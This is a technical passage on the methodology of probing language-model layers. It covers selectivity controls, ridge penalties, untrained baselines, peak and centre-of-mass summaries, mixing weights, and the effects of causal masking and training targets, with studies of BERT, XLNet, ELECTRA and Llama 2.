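Raw $R^2$ peaks at layer B and selectivity peaks at layer A, although the property is equally predictable from both. Selectivity can even be higher at the layer that contains less linear information. If $\rho$ at layer B were 0.65, selectivity there would be 0.717, still below layer A's 0.735.

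Subtracting the control score is defensible because raw $R^2$ is too low when the probe overfits, and the control score measures how much a probe can overfit at that layer. In the formulas above, raw $R^2$ falls short of $\rho$ by $(1-\rho)v$, while selectivity exceeds it by $\rho v$. Selectivity is therefore closer to $\rho$ for properties that are hard to predict ($\rho$ below 0.5), and raw $R^2$ is closer when $\rho$ is above 0.5. At $\rho = 0.2$, the two layers in the example would differ by 0.29 in raw $R^2$ but only 0.07 in selectivity.

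For ordinary least squares, dividing instead of subtracting removes the problem:

$$\frac{R^2_{\mathrm{sel}}}{1 - R^2_{\mathrm{rand}}} = \frac{\rho(1+v)}{1+v} = \rho .$$

This equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error on real ratings to its squared error on shuffled ratings. In the example, it is 0.5 for both layers.

### What a ridge penalty changes

Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regression, so these formulas do not apply exactly. The penalty limits overfitting by an amount that depends on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. With 3,200 training words and a penalty of 10,000, ridge regression multiplies each weight by $3{,}200/13{,}200$, or about 0.24. If the standard deviation is 10, the factor is 0.97 and the probe behaves almost as if it had no penalty. If it is 0.1, the factor is 0.003 and the probe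 can barely use any of the dimensions.

The same penalty therefore allows a lot of overfitting at a layer with large values and almost none at a layer with small ones, where both the real and the shuffled scores end up close to zero. A change of scale between layers can then look like a change in how much the model represents.

The choice of penalties also affects the control score. On shuffled ratings, the best penalty is infinitely strong, because it makes the probe always predict the average. Tikhomirova and Wulff kept the penalty between 1,000 and 10,000. A control score of −0.58 is about what an unpenalised probe with 1,174 dimensions would get, so even the strongest penalty was too weak for some of their vectors. A score of −0.01 corresponds to an unpenalised probe with about 32 dimensions. If the range had included much stronger penalties, the control scores would probably have been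 close to zero everywhere, and selectivity would have nearly equalled raw $R^2$.

Standardising each dimension would remove differences in scale between layers, but Tikhomirova and Wulff don't mention doing so and don't link to code that could show whether they did. Even after standardisation, a layer whose dimensions are strongly correlated would have fewer effective dimensions than one whose dimensions vary independently.

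### The effect on the 58-property experiment

Tikhomirova and Wulff do not report control scores for each layer, but their averages for the last fifth of the network give a lower limit on how much the control scores varied across layers. For encoder-only models, these averages were below the best layer by 0.054 in selectivity but only 0.027 in raw $R^2$. For decoder-only models, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.051.

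The raw $R^2$ at the layer with the highest selectivity cannot exceed the highest raw $R^2$. So at most 0.027 of the 0.054 gap can come from a difference in raw $R^2$, and at least 0.027 must come from the control scores. If the averages for both measures cover the same cases, subtracting the control accounts for at least half of the late decline in selectivity in encoder-only models and at least about a quarter in decoder-only models.

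The probes therefore overfit less in the last layers than at the layers with the highest selectivity. This helps explain why, in encoder-only models, many of the best layers by raw $R^2$ are near the output but few of the best layers by selectivity are. Less overfitting makes late layers look better than they are when judged by raw $R^2$ and, for properties that are easy to predict, worse than they are when judged by selectivity.

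Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model with the same raw score but less overfitting would have a lower selectivity. For the first layer of Gemma-3, dividing selectivity by 1 minus the control score gives about 0.62, which is between the raw $R^2$ of 0.56 and the selectivity of 0.72. This is only a rough estimate because of the ridge penalty.

This weakens the finding that properties differ in depth less. If every property were equally predictable from all layers, selectivity would be $\rho(1+v)$ and would peak at the layer where $v$ is highest. Frequency and valence would then peak at the same layer, so overfitting alone could create a shared peak but not an order among the properties.

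### Probing a model that has learned nothing

Arbitrary labels test what the probe can learn by itself, while an untrained model tests how much the probe can get from the architecture and the input without learned weights. For the second test, the researcher runs the same texts through a network of the same design with random weights, then trains the same probe on its hidden states.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that untrained recurrent networks gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as trained ones, as Hewitt and Liang describe the study. Random weights scramble the input but still preserve the word's identity, so a probe with enough training examples can learn each word's usual tag. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe fewer examples, the trained networks did clearly better.

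Hewitt and Liang's random recurrent layer supports the same conclusion, although it is only partly untrained because it receives ELMo's trained word vectors. It has lower selectivity than either trained layer. Together, the two controls show that the probe can reach nearly the same accuracy on the random layer as on the trained layers by relying more on word identity.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the test data. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions on 17 datasets. In many of these datasets, most test items also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a probe could have memorised the answer. They removed these items and retested the probes.

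The table shows their results for BERT with a linear probe on five of the datasets. The accuracies before removal are calculated from the accuracies after removal and the percentage drops that they report.

| Task | Items removed | Trained, before | Trained, after | Random, before | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 24.8% |
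| Types of names (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 92.9% | 88.0% | 50.7% | 35.8% |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1% | 73.3% | 67.8% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 68.9% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 63.1% |

For parts of speech, the gap between trained and random BERT grows from 31 to 59 points after the removal, though the second figure is based on fewer than 3% of the original test items. For semantic roles and relations between nouns, which are closer to meaning, the gap was more than 20 points before the removal and hardly changes, so memorisation does not explain trained BERT's lead on these two tasks. For grammatical links, a linear probe finds little difference between the models before or after the removal. An MLP probe scores 86.7% on the remaining items with trained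 BERT and 80.1% with random BERT, so the size of the gap on this task depends on the probe.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed only the top layer, so their results can't show whether an untrained baseline would move a peak. Testing this requires the untrained model's score at every layer. For example, a classification token's vector contains nothing about the text at layer 0, so an untrained encoder's score should also rise from chance in later layers. Any part of the rise that appears in both the trained and untrained models does not come from training.

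For word ratings, an untrained model would show how much the probe learns from the way the tokeniser splits words. Its random vectors give the probe no information about a new word that is a single token. But a new word split into several tokens may share the ending "ness" with abstract words in the training set, and its number of tokens may indicate that it is rare. Shuffling the ratings can't expose these clues, because it also breaks their link with the ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff do not report a baseline from an untrained model.

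A trained model that beats its untrained version has learned something useful for the task, but this could still be a fixed fact about each word. Pimentel and colleagues therefore provide a useful comparison with fastText, which is also trained but gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT often failed to beat fastText on parts of speech, and its largest estimated gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. When the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT beat fastText in all 11 languages. Its largest gain was 0.55 bits, in English, or about 12% of the total uncertainty.

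This kind of comparison is more useful than one with an untrained model for claims about meaning in context. For claims about concreteness or valence, the main alternative explanation is often a correlated property such as word frequency. A trained model represents frequency too, so a probe that does better on the trained model than on an untrained one may still be relying on frequency. To rule this out, a researcher could use conditional probing with word frequency as the baseline.

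## How a layer profile becomes a single location

A layer profile contains one score per layer, but a claim about location usually rests on a single number. Researchers get this number by taking the peak layer or the centre of mass. In a third method, learned mixing weights, they train one probe on all the layers at once and examine how much weight each layer receives. The three methods can put the same property at different depths in the same model.

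### The peak and the centre of mass

The peak layer is the layer $\ell$ with the highest score $s_\ell$. The centre of mass is

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,(s_\ell - b)}{\sum_\ell (s_\ell - b)},$$

where $b$ is either 0, which gives the centre of the raw scores, or the lowest score in the profile.

Suppose a model has five layers with scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.47. The next table gives each summary as a relative depth, for this profile and for two versions that each change one score.

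| Profile | Peak | Centre, raw scores | Centre, lowest score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.675 |
| Fourth score raised to 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.681 |
| Fifth score lowered to 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.531 |

Raising the fourth score by 0.02 moves the peak by a fifth of the network, because the peak depends only on which layer scores highest. The centre of mass hardly moves, since it uses every layer. But that is also a weakness, because when the last layer's score drops sharply, the subtracted centre moves from 0.675 to 0.531 even though the best layer and its score stay the same.

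The raw centre has a further problem, which becomes visible when the formula is rewritten as

$$C = \bar{\ell} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\ell, s)}{\bar{s} - b}.$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average layer number, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and the covariance measures whether scores rise or fall with depth. A flat profile has a covariance of zero, so its centre is the middle of the layer numbers, which is 0.60 in the example. If the scores vary little compared with their average, the second term is tiny and the raw centre stays near the middle whatever the profile's shape. Subtracting the lowest score shrinks the denominator from 0.48 to 0.08, which makes the distance from the middle six times larger and also increases the effect of noise.

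Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used the raw centre of mass. They trained probes to recognise whether two words are synonyms, antonyms, or a general and a more specific term, in three decoder-only models with 6, 12 and 32 layers. The centre of mass was near 0.5 for every relation in every model, while the peaks varied with no consistent order. They conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, but the centres don't support this, because a flat profile also gives 0.5 on their scale. If accuracy rose steadily from 0.70 at the first of 32 layers to 0.80 at the last, the raw centre would still be 0.51, even though the peak would be at the last layer.

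A profile can also have two high regions, which no single number can describe. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as the last letter of a word. They asked each model for the fact and read the hidden state of the prompt's final token. All the models had a similar bump in accuracy at about 10% of the depth. Accuracy rose again past the halfway point, much further in large models than in small ones. In small models, the best layer could therefore be among the first few. As models grow, the early signal stays at the same depth and the later one becomes stronger than it, so a plot of peak depth against model size might wrongly suggest that spelling information moves deeper. The centre of mass could fall between the two, at a depth where neither signal is strongest.

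### Mixing weights and the BERT pipeline

Tenney and colleagues did not base their pipeline on separate probes for each layer. For each task $\tau$, they trained one probe on a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all the layers of BERT:

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)} .$$

The weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma_\tau$ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts both along with the probe. Tenney and colleagues took a high weight as evidence that the layer has more information about the task, and summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$.

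They also trained a series of cumulative probes. The probe $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ can use layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it, so the gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}) .$$

Averaging the layer numbers with these gains as weights gives the expected layer:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}} .$$

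This is roughly the first layer at which the probe labels an item correctly, excluding items it already labels correctly at layer 0 and items it never labels correctly.

Both measures showed the general progression from parts of speech to coreference, and the 12-layer version of BERT had much the same order as the 24-layer one. But the two measures disagreed about depth, so the evidence for the order is better than the evidence for any particular layer. In the 24-layer model, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many items at early layers from shallow cues, and only the harder ones need the later layers.

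The order is also an average over many sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified "Toronto" as the thing being smoked. The probes therefore settled a semantic role before the type of name, the reverse of the usual order.

If the mixing weights are uniform over layers 0 to 24, as they nearly were for some semantic tasks, the centre of gravity is 12 even if the information isn't concentrated in any layer. Neighbouring layers also often contain similar vectors, so weight can shift between them with almost no effect on the probe's predictions.

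The expected layer is distorted when adding a layer makes the probe worse, which happened in the last one or two layers of BERT. Suppose the gains over five layers are 0.10, 0.08, 0.02, 0 and −0.04. The expected layer is then $0.12/0.16 = 0.75$, which is below the first layer the formula counts. Without the drop at the last layer, it would be 1.6.

### How the choice of sentences changes the order

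The expected layer also depends on which items are in the dataset. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the cumulative probing on the 12-layer BERT and measured each item's context length, the distance between the first and last token that the label concerns. For a name, this is the length of the name, and for a grammatical dependency, it is the distance between the two words. In four of the seven tasks, the expected layer rose when they allowed items with longer context lengths.

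Averaging over items of different lengths can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 4 when short and 6 when long, and names have 5 when short and 7 when long. Dependencies come first at both lengths. But if 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the names are short, the averages are 5.8 for dependencies and 5.2 for names, so names appear to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues constructed such a case from real data. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every range of lengths, but a higher one when the researchers compared dependencies of length 9 or more with names of length 3 to 5.

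A fairer comparison gives both tasks the same distribution of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, Slobodkin and colleagues calculated

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left(E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1]\right) P(c \mid t_1),$$

where $E[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for items of length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of items of that length in the first task. For one pair of tasks, this changed the difference by 1.24 layers and made it more than 50 times larger. For another, it removed 86% of the difference.

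Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original results but objected to the interpretation, since part of the apparent order from syntax to meaning could be an order from short items to long ones. By choosing the lengths freely for each task, they could put the seven tasks in 196 different orders. That is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, and many of the 196 require unrealistic datasets, so the result doesn't prove that the order is arbitrary.

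### Vector length and mixing weights in XLNet

More basically, mixing weights are misleading when vectors differ in length between layers. A layer contributes $s^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)}$ to the sum, so a layer with shorter vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much as the others. Suppose two layers, numbered 0 and 1, have vectors of lengths 1 and 10. If the probe works best with equal contributions, training will push the weights towards 0.91 and 0.09. The centre of gravity is then 0.09 instead of 0.5, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that nearly all the information is in layer 0.

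*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in XLNet, a model that learns to predict the words of a text in random order. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the lengths of the vectors for 500 tokens at every layer. In BERT the average length stayed about the same throughout, but in XLNet the vectors were far shorter at layer 0 than at later layers. An earlier study had found a large mixing weight on XLNet's layer 0 and concluded that the model relies heavily on that layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight may only have compensated for the short vectors. Rescaling the vectors before mixing reduces the problem, and they report this version in an appendix.

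For their main comparison, they used description length to probe each layer separately in 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which learns to detect words that another model has replaced. They expressed the result as compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. A higher value means the labels are easier to learn from that layer. They summarised each profile by its raw centre of mass and concluded that linguistic information is concentrated earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and mostly deeper in ELECTRA.

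The next table gives the peak layer and the raw centre of mass for each task, calculated from the published compression scores for layers 0 to 12.

| Task | BERT, peak | BERT, centre | XLNet, peak | XLNet, centre | ELECTRA, peak | ELECTRA, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8 | 6.52 | 6 | 6.11 | 8 | 6.70 |
| Types of names | 9 | 6.55 | 4 | 6.02 | 6 | 6.36 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 6.32 | 4 | 5.98 | 7 | 6.36 |
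| Coreference | 9 | 6.53 | 9 | 6.14 | 10 | 6.82 |
| Relations between nouns | 9 | 6.62 | 10 | 6.42 | 8 | 6.65 |

The peaks range from layer 4 to layer 10, but all 15 centres are within 0.84 layers of one another. A flat profile would have a centre of 6. Subtracting the lowest score from each profile spreads the centres over about 2.3 layers without changing the order of the three models on any task.

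The claim about XLNet is better supported than the one about ELECTRA. XLNet's centre of mass is the shallowest on all five tasks. Its peak comes before BERT's on three tasks, at the same layer on coreference, and one layer later on relations between nouns. The claim about ELECTRA depends on which summary is used. ELECTRA is deeper than BERT on four tasks by centre of mass, though by less than 0.05 of a layer on two of them. By peak layer, it is deeper only on coreference, and it is shallower on names and relations.

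ELECTRA's centre is deeper mainly because it loses less information towards the output than BERT does, and less because it accumulates the information later. On dependencies, compression peaks at layer 8 in both models, but at the last layer it is 11.1 in BERT and 13.6 in ELECTRA.

The centre can be misleading on its own. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the centres usually moved to earlier layers. For names in XLNet, the centre moved from 6.02 to 5.78, but the peak moved from layer 4 to layer 5. The centre moved earlier because compression at the last layer halved, from 10.8 to 5.4.

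Two other results support the difference between XLNet and BERT. When Fayyaz and colleagues trained classifiers for three practical tasks on each layer, XLNet did best in shallower layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Li's probe-free measure of how improbable hidden states are could tell the unacceptable sentence of a pair from the acceptable one. Of 12 layers, the best was layer 6 in XLNet, 9 in BERT and 11 in RoBERTa. Because such different methods agree, XLNet's earlier location is unlikely to be a product of the probe or the summary.

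### What happens when researchers pick the best layer

The score at the best layer is too high on average, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that noise has pushed up. Suppose every layer has the same true score, and each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will then exceed the true score by an average of about $1.63\sigma$ with 12 layers, $1.97\sigma$ with 25, and $2.34\sigma$ with 65. Researchers usually test all layers on the same items, so the layers share part of the error, and that part doesn't affect which layer scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of $r$ between layers, these figures are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$.

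Choosing the layer on held-out data corrects the upward bias in the best layer's score. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three parts. For each part, they chose the layer that did best on the other two and reported its accuracy on the remaining part. Taking the best layer without this step would have given accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. Each task had 800 examples, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.015, and the best score among 12 equally good layers with independent errors would be about 0.025 too high. The smaller difference they found is consistent with errors that are partly shared and layers that aren't all equally good.

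Acharya and colleagues note that their layer selection was not fully separate from the test, because they chose the layer for each part using the accuracy of probes that had been trained on some of that part. They found no sign that the bias was larger in deeper models, but this is less informative than it seems because they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so the number of candidate layers was always the same.

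A bias of 0.019 is small compared with the 0.112 that context added to median selectivity in Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, but it is nearly twice the difference between the two best layers in the five-layer example. Noise of this size therefore has a large effect on which layer scores highest, even though its effect on the top score is modest.

Suppose the difference between any two layers' scores in this example has a standard error of 0.02. Layer 4, whose true score is 0.01 lower than layer 3's, will then score higher than layer 3 in 31% of repetitions, and layer 2, whose true score is 0.02 lower, will do so in 16%. If the profile is flat and the errors are equal, every layer is equally likely to have the highest score. The average peak over many properties or models will then be near the middle of the network. An average peak depth of about 0.5 is therefore not evidence of a peak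 in the middle unless the individual profiles also peak there. The flat profiles that Tikhomirova and Wulff found with contextualised words are the most susceptible to this problem.

Held-out selection does not solve this problem. It gives an unbiased score for the chosen layer, but it can choose a different layer for each part of the data, and all of these layers may be slightly worse than the true best. If the choices differ widely, their spread helps show how uncertain the location is.

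Noise comes not only from the test items but also from random seeds and training rounds, as Niu and colleagues found when they re-examined the BERT pipeline. If two runs of the same probe can peak at different layers, a single run is weak evidence about the model, however many test items it used.

The spacing of the layers also limits precision. Acharya and colleagues estimate that their 12 probed layers can locate a change only to within about 0.08 of the depth. In Diera and Scherp's smallest model, which has six layers, moving the peak by one layer changes its relative depth by 0.2, compared with about 0.03 in their 32-layer model. A difference of 0.1 between these two models would be less than one layer in the smaller model and about three layers in the larger one.

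### What to report instead of a bare peak

The most useful replacement is the range of layers whose scores are within error of the best. For each layer, the researcher calculates the difference from the best layer on the same test items, along with the standard error of that difference, and keeps the layer if the difference is less than about two standard errors. In the five-layer example with a standard error of 0.02, this keeps layers 2 to 4, or relative depths of 0.4 to 0.8. When the fourth layer's score rises to 0.53, the peak moves from 0.6 to 0.8 but the range stays the same.

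A limit of two standard errors rules out other layers a little too readily, because the researcher has already picked the best layer out of many. With 24 other layers to compare, a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the limit to about three standard errors and widens the range. Repeated cross-validation can produce 50 scores per layer, as it did for Tikhomirova and Wulff, but dividing the spread of the scores by $\sqrt{50}$ underestimates the standard error because the training sets overlap heavily.

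A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of the peak directly. Diera and Scherp repeatedly resampled their test set with replacement, found the peak each time, and reported the interval containing 95% of the results. The intervals were broad, which led them to conclude that no particular layers are responsible for these relations. They kept the trained probes fixed, so even these intervals leave out the variation from new training words and random seeds.

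When a profile has two high regions, reporting separate results for early and late layers is better than reporting one range. Acharya and colleagues analysed the first quarter and the last half of the network separately, and found that the effect of asking the question grew with model size only in the last half. Any such summary should appear with the scores for every layer, so that readers can check the claim using a different summary, as they can with the scores from XLNet and ELECTRA.

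## What causal masking and the training target do to each layer

Some differences between layer profiles come from the models themselves, not the researcher's choices. Encoder-only and decoder-only models differ in which tokens each position can attend to and in what the last layer has to predict. The causal mask strictly limits each hidden state in a decoder-only model to information from its own token and earlier ones. The training target is a reason to expect a word's meaning to fade near the output, but does not guarantee it.

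### Later words cannot change an earlier hidden state

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the tokens of a text and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Under a causal mask, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$ at every layer. This follows by induction over layers.

At layer 0, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the vocabulary vector of $x_i$, plus a vector for position $i$ in some models. Neither vector depends on later tokens.

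Now suppose the claim holds at layer $\ell$ for every position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, define masked and unmasked attention with a single formula. In simplified notation, the output of one attention head at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{c} \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is a fixed linear function of token $j$'s normalised hidden state, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend only on the hidden states of token $i$ and of tokens 1 to $c$. Unmasked attention sets $c = n$ and causal attention sets $c = i$. With $c = i$, the sum uses only $h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}$, and by assumption none of these depends on a token after $i$. The remaining steps of the layer treat each token separately, so $h_i^{(\ell+1)}$ doesn't depend on later tokens either.

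The phrases "The bank by the river" and "The bank by the counter" share their first four words, so a decoder-only model gives each of those words, including "bank", the same hidden state in both phrases at every layer, apart from rounding. Only the last word's hidden states differ. In an encoder-only model, the sum for "bank" at layer 1 already includes a term for "river" or "counter", so the hidden states for "bank" can differ from that layer onwards, though they may barely differ if the model gives that term almost no weight.

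### What this rules out for probes

A probe that reads only the vector for "bank" must give the same answer for both phrases, whether or not it is linear. If one label is "riverside" and the other is "financial", the probe gets one of them wrong at every layer. If a share $p$ of a test set is made up of such pairs, the probe's accuracy can't exceed $1 - p/2$, which is 80% when $p$ is 40%.

Fixed ratings such as concreteness are less affected. A decoder-only model loses some clues from the right-hand context, but the labels never conflict.

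From layer 1 up, each token can attend to everything before it, so the limit is also the same at every layer. The mask can therefore lower a decoder's whole profile, but it doesn't explain why the profile would fall towards the output.

Two hidden states of the same word can also differ for reasons unrelated to its sense. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits hidden states into statistically independent components and shows that four uses of "bank" in one paragraph contain different mixtures of these components across layers. Some of the components relate to meaning and others to grammar or position.

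Causal masking matters for the test sentences in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), which compared the hidden states of ambiguous words in three decoder-only models. One of its example pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The vectors for "bank" will differ, but "river", "muddy", "deposit" and "money" can't be the reason, because they all come after it. In other examples, such as "grizzly bear" and "wireless mouse", the clue comes first.

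In a decoder-only model, swapping the hidden states at "bank" between "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" changes nothing, because the two sentences are identical up to that word. A researcher studying word senses in such a model should check that the clue to a word's sense comes before the word.

The simplest way around the limit is to read a later token. The hidden state of "river", or of a full stop after it, can reflect the whole phrase. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) describes using a passage's final token as standard practice for probing decoder-only models. A probe can also combine tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated drug groups almost perfectly when given the sum of the token vectors in a group's name, but did much worse with single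 tokens. The mask explains part of this difference, because the first token of a name can't reflect the later ones.

A researcher can also feed in the text twice and read the word's hidden state in the second copy. The second "bank" comes after the whole first copy, including "river", so its hidden state can reflect the complete phrase.

### What the last layer has to predict

A language model turns each final hidden state $h_i^{(L)}$ into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Next-token training and masked-word training minimise

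$$-\sum_{i} \log p\left(x_{i+1} \mid h_i^{(L)}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_{i \in M} \log p\left(x_i \mid h_i^{(L)}\right),$$

respectively, where $M$ is a random selection of positions. In "The river bank was muddy", the final hidden state of "bank" should favour "was" in a decoder-only model and "bank" in a masked-word model.

BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model may therefore have to predict the original word at any position, even if the text shows a different one.

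Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, point out that a token's hidden state both helps predict the output at its own position and supplies information to other tokens. No attention follows the last layer, so the final hidden state is used only to predict the output at its own position. In a decoder-only model, training therefore does not directly reward keeping a fact about "bank" in that token's final hidden state unless the fact helps predict the next token.

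But information that is no longer useful remains in the hidden state unless an update cancels or obscures it, because each layer adds to the previous state. A word's sense also often helps predict what comes next, since different words tend to follow "bank" when it means a riverbank than when it means a savings bank. The training target can therefore explain a late decline, but it doesn't determine where the decline begins or how large it is. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, the average decline in decoder-only models was small.

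### The same network with three training targets

Voita and colleagues tested the effect of the target by training six-layer transformers to predict the next word, restore masked words, or translate from English. For each comparison they used the same training data, architecture and initial weights. In the translation model, they examined the part that reads the English sentence, where every token can attend to the whole text.

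To measure how much a hidden state reveals about its own input word, they collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces. They sorted the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the word.

Information about the input token's identity fell steadily with depth in the next-word model and much less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, which Voita and colleagues describe as a stage of encoding context followed by a stage of reconstructing the token. A second method, which checked whether a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave very similar curves.

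They also tracked grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with to its left and right. Through the layers of the next-word model, the left-side part of the label became easier to recover and then harder, while the right-side part became easier. This fits a gradual shift from information about the text so far to information about the text to come.

The translation and masked-word models have the same kind of attention, but only the masked-word model rebuilds the word near the output, so this difference must come from the training target. The next-word model's steeper loss of information about the word is harder to interpret because that model also has a causal mask. Voita and colleagues give both the missing right-hand context and the different target as possible reasons why its hidden states differ from those of the other two models.

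The recovery also doesn't show that the hidden state had lost the word's identity. Clusters capture only the largest differences between vectors, so the identity may have become less prominent in the middle layers without disappearing.

Voita and colleagues suggested in 2019 that next-word training might be worse for pretraining because a hidden state ends up representing neither the current word nor the future well. Their argument concerns the vector at the word's own position, but later results from a much larger decoder-only model show that a word's meaning can be easy to read at another position.

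### Word senses in Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the word-in-context task, in which two sentences contain the same word and the model has to decide whether it has the same meaning in both. At each layer of Llama 2, they calculated the cosine similarity of the word's two hidden states and answered "same" if it was above a threshold, without training a classifier. They chose the thresholds on 638 items and tested them on 1,400 others. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people score 80%.

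They input each sentence in several ways. In one version, they used the original sentence. In another, they repeated the sentence and took the word's vector from the second copy. In a third, they asked what the word means "in one word" and used the vector of the final colon. They also tested BERT Large on the original sentences.

Before comparing the vectors, they corrected for anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to crowd into a narrow cone, which gives even unrelated words a high cosine similarity. The table gives the best accuracy with and without this correction, and the layer where each occurred. Llama 2 has 32 layers and BERT Large has 24.

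| Model and vector | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Peak layer | Corrected accuracy (%) | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, word in the original sentence | 60.9 | 6 | 63.6 | 11 |
| Llama 2, word in the second copy | 64.5 | 9 | 68.1 | 8 |
| Llama 2, final colon of the question | 71.1 | 28 | 72.7 | 21 |
| BERT Large, word in the original sentence | 67.8 | 23 | 71.0 | 22 |

The peaks for the word itself range from layer 6 to layer 11, which is wider than the "layers 6–8" in Marques and colleagues' summary of this work.

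To see what the correction does, suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and a part $d$ that is specific to the occurrence and at right angles to $c$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the specific parts $d$ and $d'$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert \lVert d' \rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert d' \rVert^2}} .$$

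Suppose $c$ has length 3 and the specific parts all have length 1. Two pairs with $\cos\theta$ of 0.2 and 0.8 then have similarities of 0.92 and 0.98. The similarities are closer together but in the same order, and a separate threshold at each layer can allow for the compression.

The pairs' ranking by similarity can change when the specific parts differ in length. If one specific part in the second pair has length 3, that pair's similarity drops to 0.85, below the first pair's 0.92, even though the second pair's specific parts point in more similar directions. Subtracting the shared vector restores the values of 0.2 and 0.8.

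Liu and colleagues standardised the vectors across examples, which subtracts the average and stops a few large dimensions from dominating the comparison. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. It also moved Llama 2's peak five layers deeper for the original sentences and seven layers shallower for the question. Anisotropy is less of a problem for a trained linear probe, because its constant term can absorb a shared vector.

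Repeating the sentence helps separate the effects of the mask and the training target. It lets the word's vector include context that the mask had blocked, and corrected accuracy rises by 4.5 points. With 1,400 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Some of the gain could instead come from moving words out of the first position, where attention sinks can distort the vectors.

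The corrected peak is at layer 8 with repetition, which makes the right-hand context available, and at layer 11 without it. Accuracy falls in the higher layers in both cases. If missing context caused this late decline, repetition should move the peak towards the output. This suggests that the decline comes from the training target, or from something else about how Llama 2 developed in training, rather than from missing context.

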